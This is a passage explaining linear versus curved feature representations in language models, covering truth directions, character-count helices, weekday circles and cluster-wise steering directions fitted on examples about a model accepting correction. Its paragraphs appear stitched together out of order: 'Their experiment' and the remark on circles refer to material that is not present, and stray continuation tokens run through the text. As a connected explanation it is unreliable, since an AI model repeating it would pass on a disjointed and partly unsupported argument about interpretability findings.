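There is a lot of evidence for straight directions. Engels and colleagues accept that earlier research had "convincingly shown the existence of one-dimensional features". They cite studies that found straight directions for whether a statement is true, the state of an Othello board, and quantities such as longitude, latitude and year of birth. Even older word models, trained only on which words occur together, contained directions that corresponded to concepts. Gupta and colleagues changed the predicted hour by moving along the direction for time of day.

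Their experiment is stronger evidence than a successful linear prediction. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count from the activations by linear regression with an R² of 0.985, even though the counts lay on a curve. This can happen because a helix advances steadily along its axis as it winds around it. A linear regression can predict the count from the position along the axis and ignore the winding, which the model needs to compare the count with the line width.

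The same model uses nearly straight representations when they are sufficient. Near the end of its computation, it represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where the line must break. When Gurnee and colleagues applied this boundary to real text, it ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen place without one 91% of the time. They suggest that less curvature is enough because the numbers cover a much smaller range.

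It is also unclear how common circles are. Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them. The finding is still consistent with much of the linear hypothesis, because a circle lies in a plane and the model can still add the weekday's two numbers to its other features.

A straight direction may be good enough for steering over a short distance, even if the activations lie on a curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) took activations from a set of examples about whether a model accepts correction, divided them into clusters, and found the best straight direction for each cluster. These directions differed substantially from the single direction for the whole set, which was a compromise between them. Anyone who plans to steer a model can make the same comparison first, and if the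 cluster directions nearly agree, there is little reason to fit a curve.
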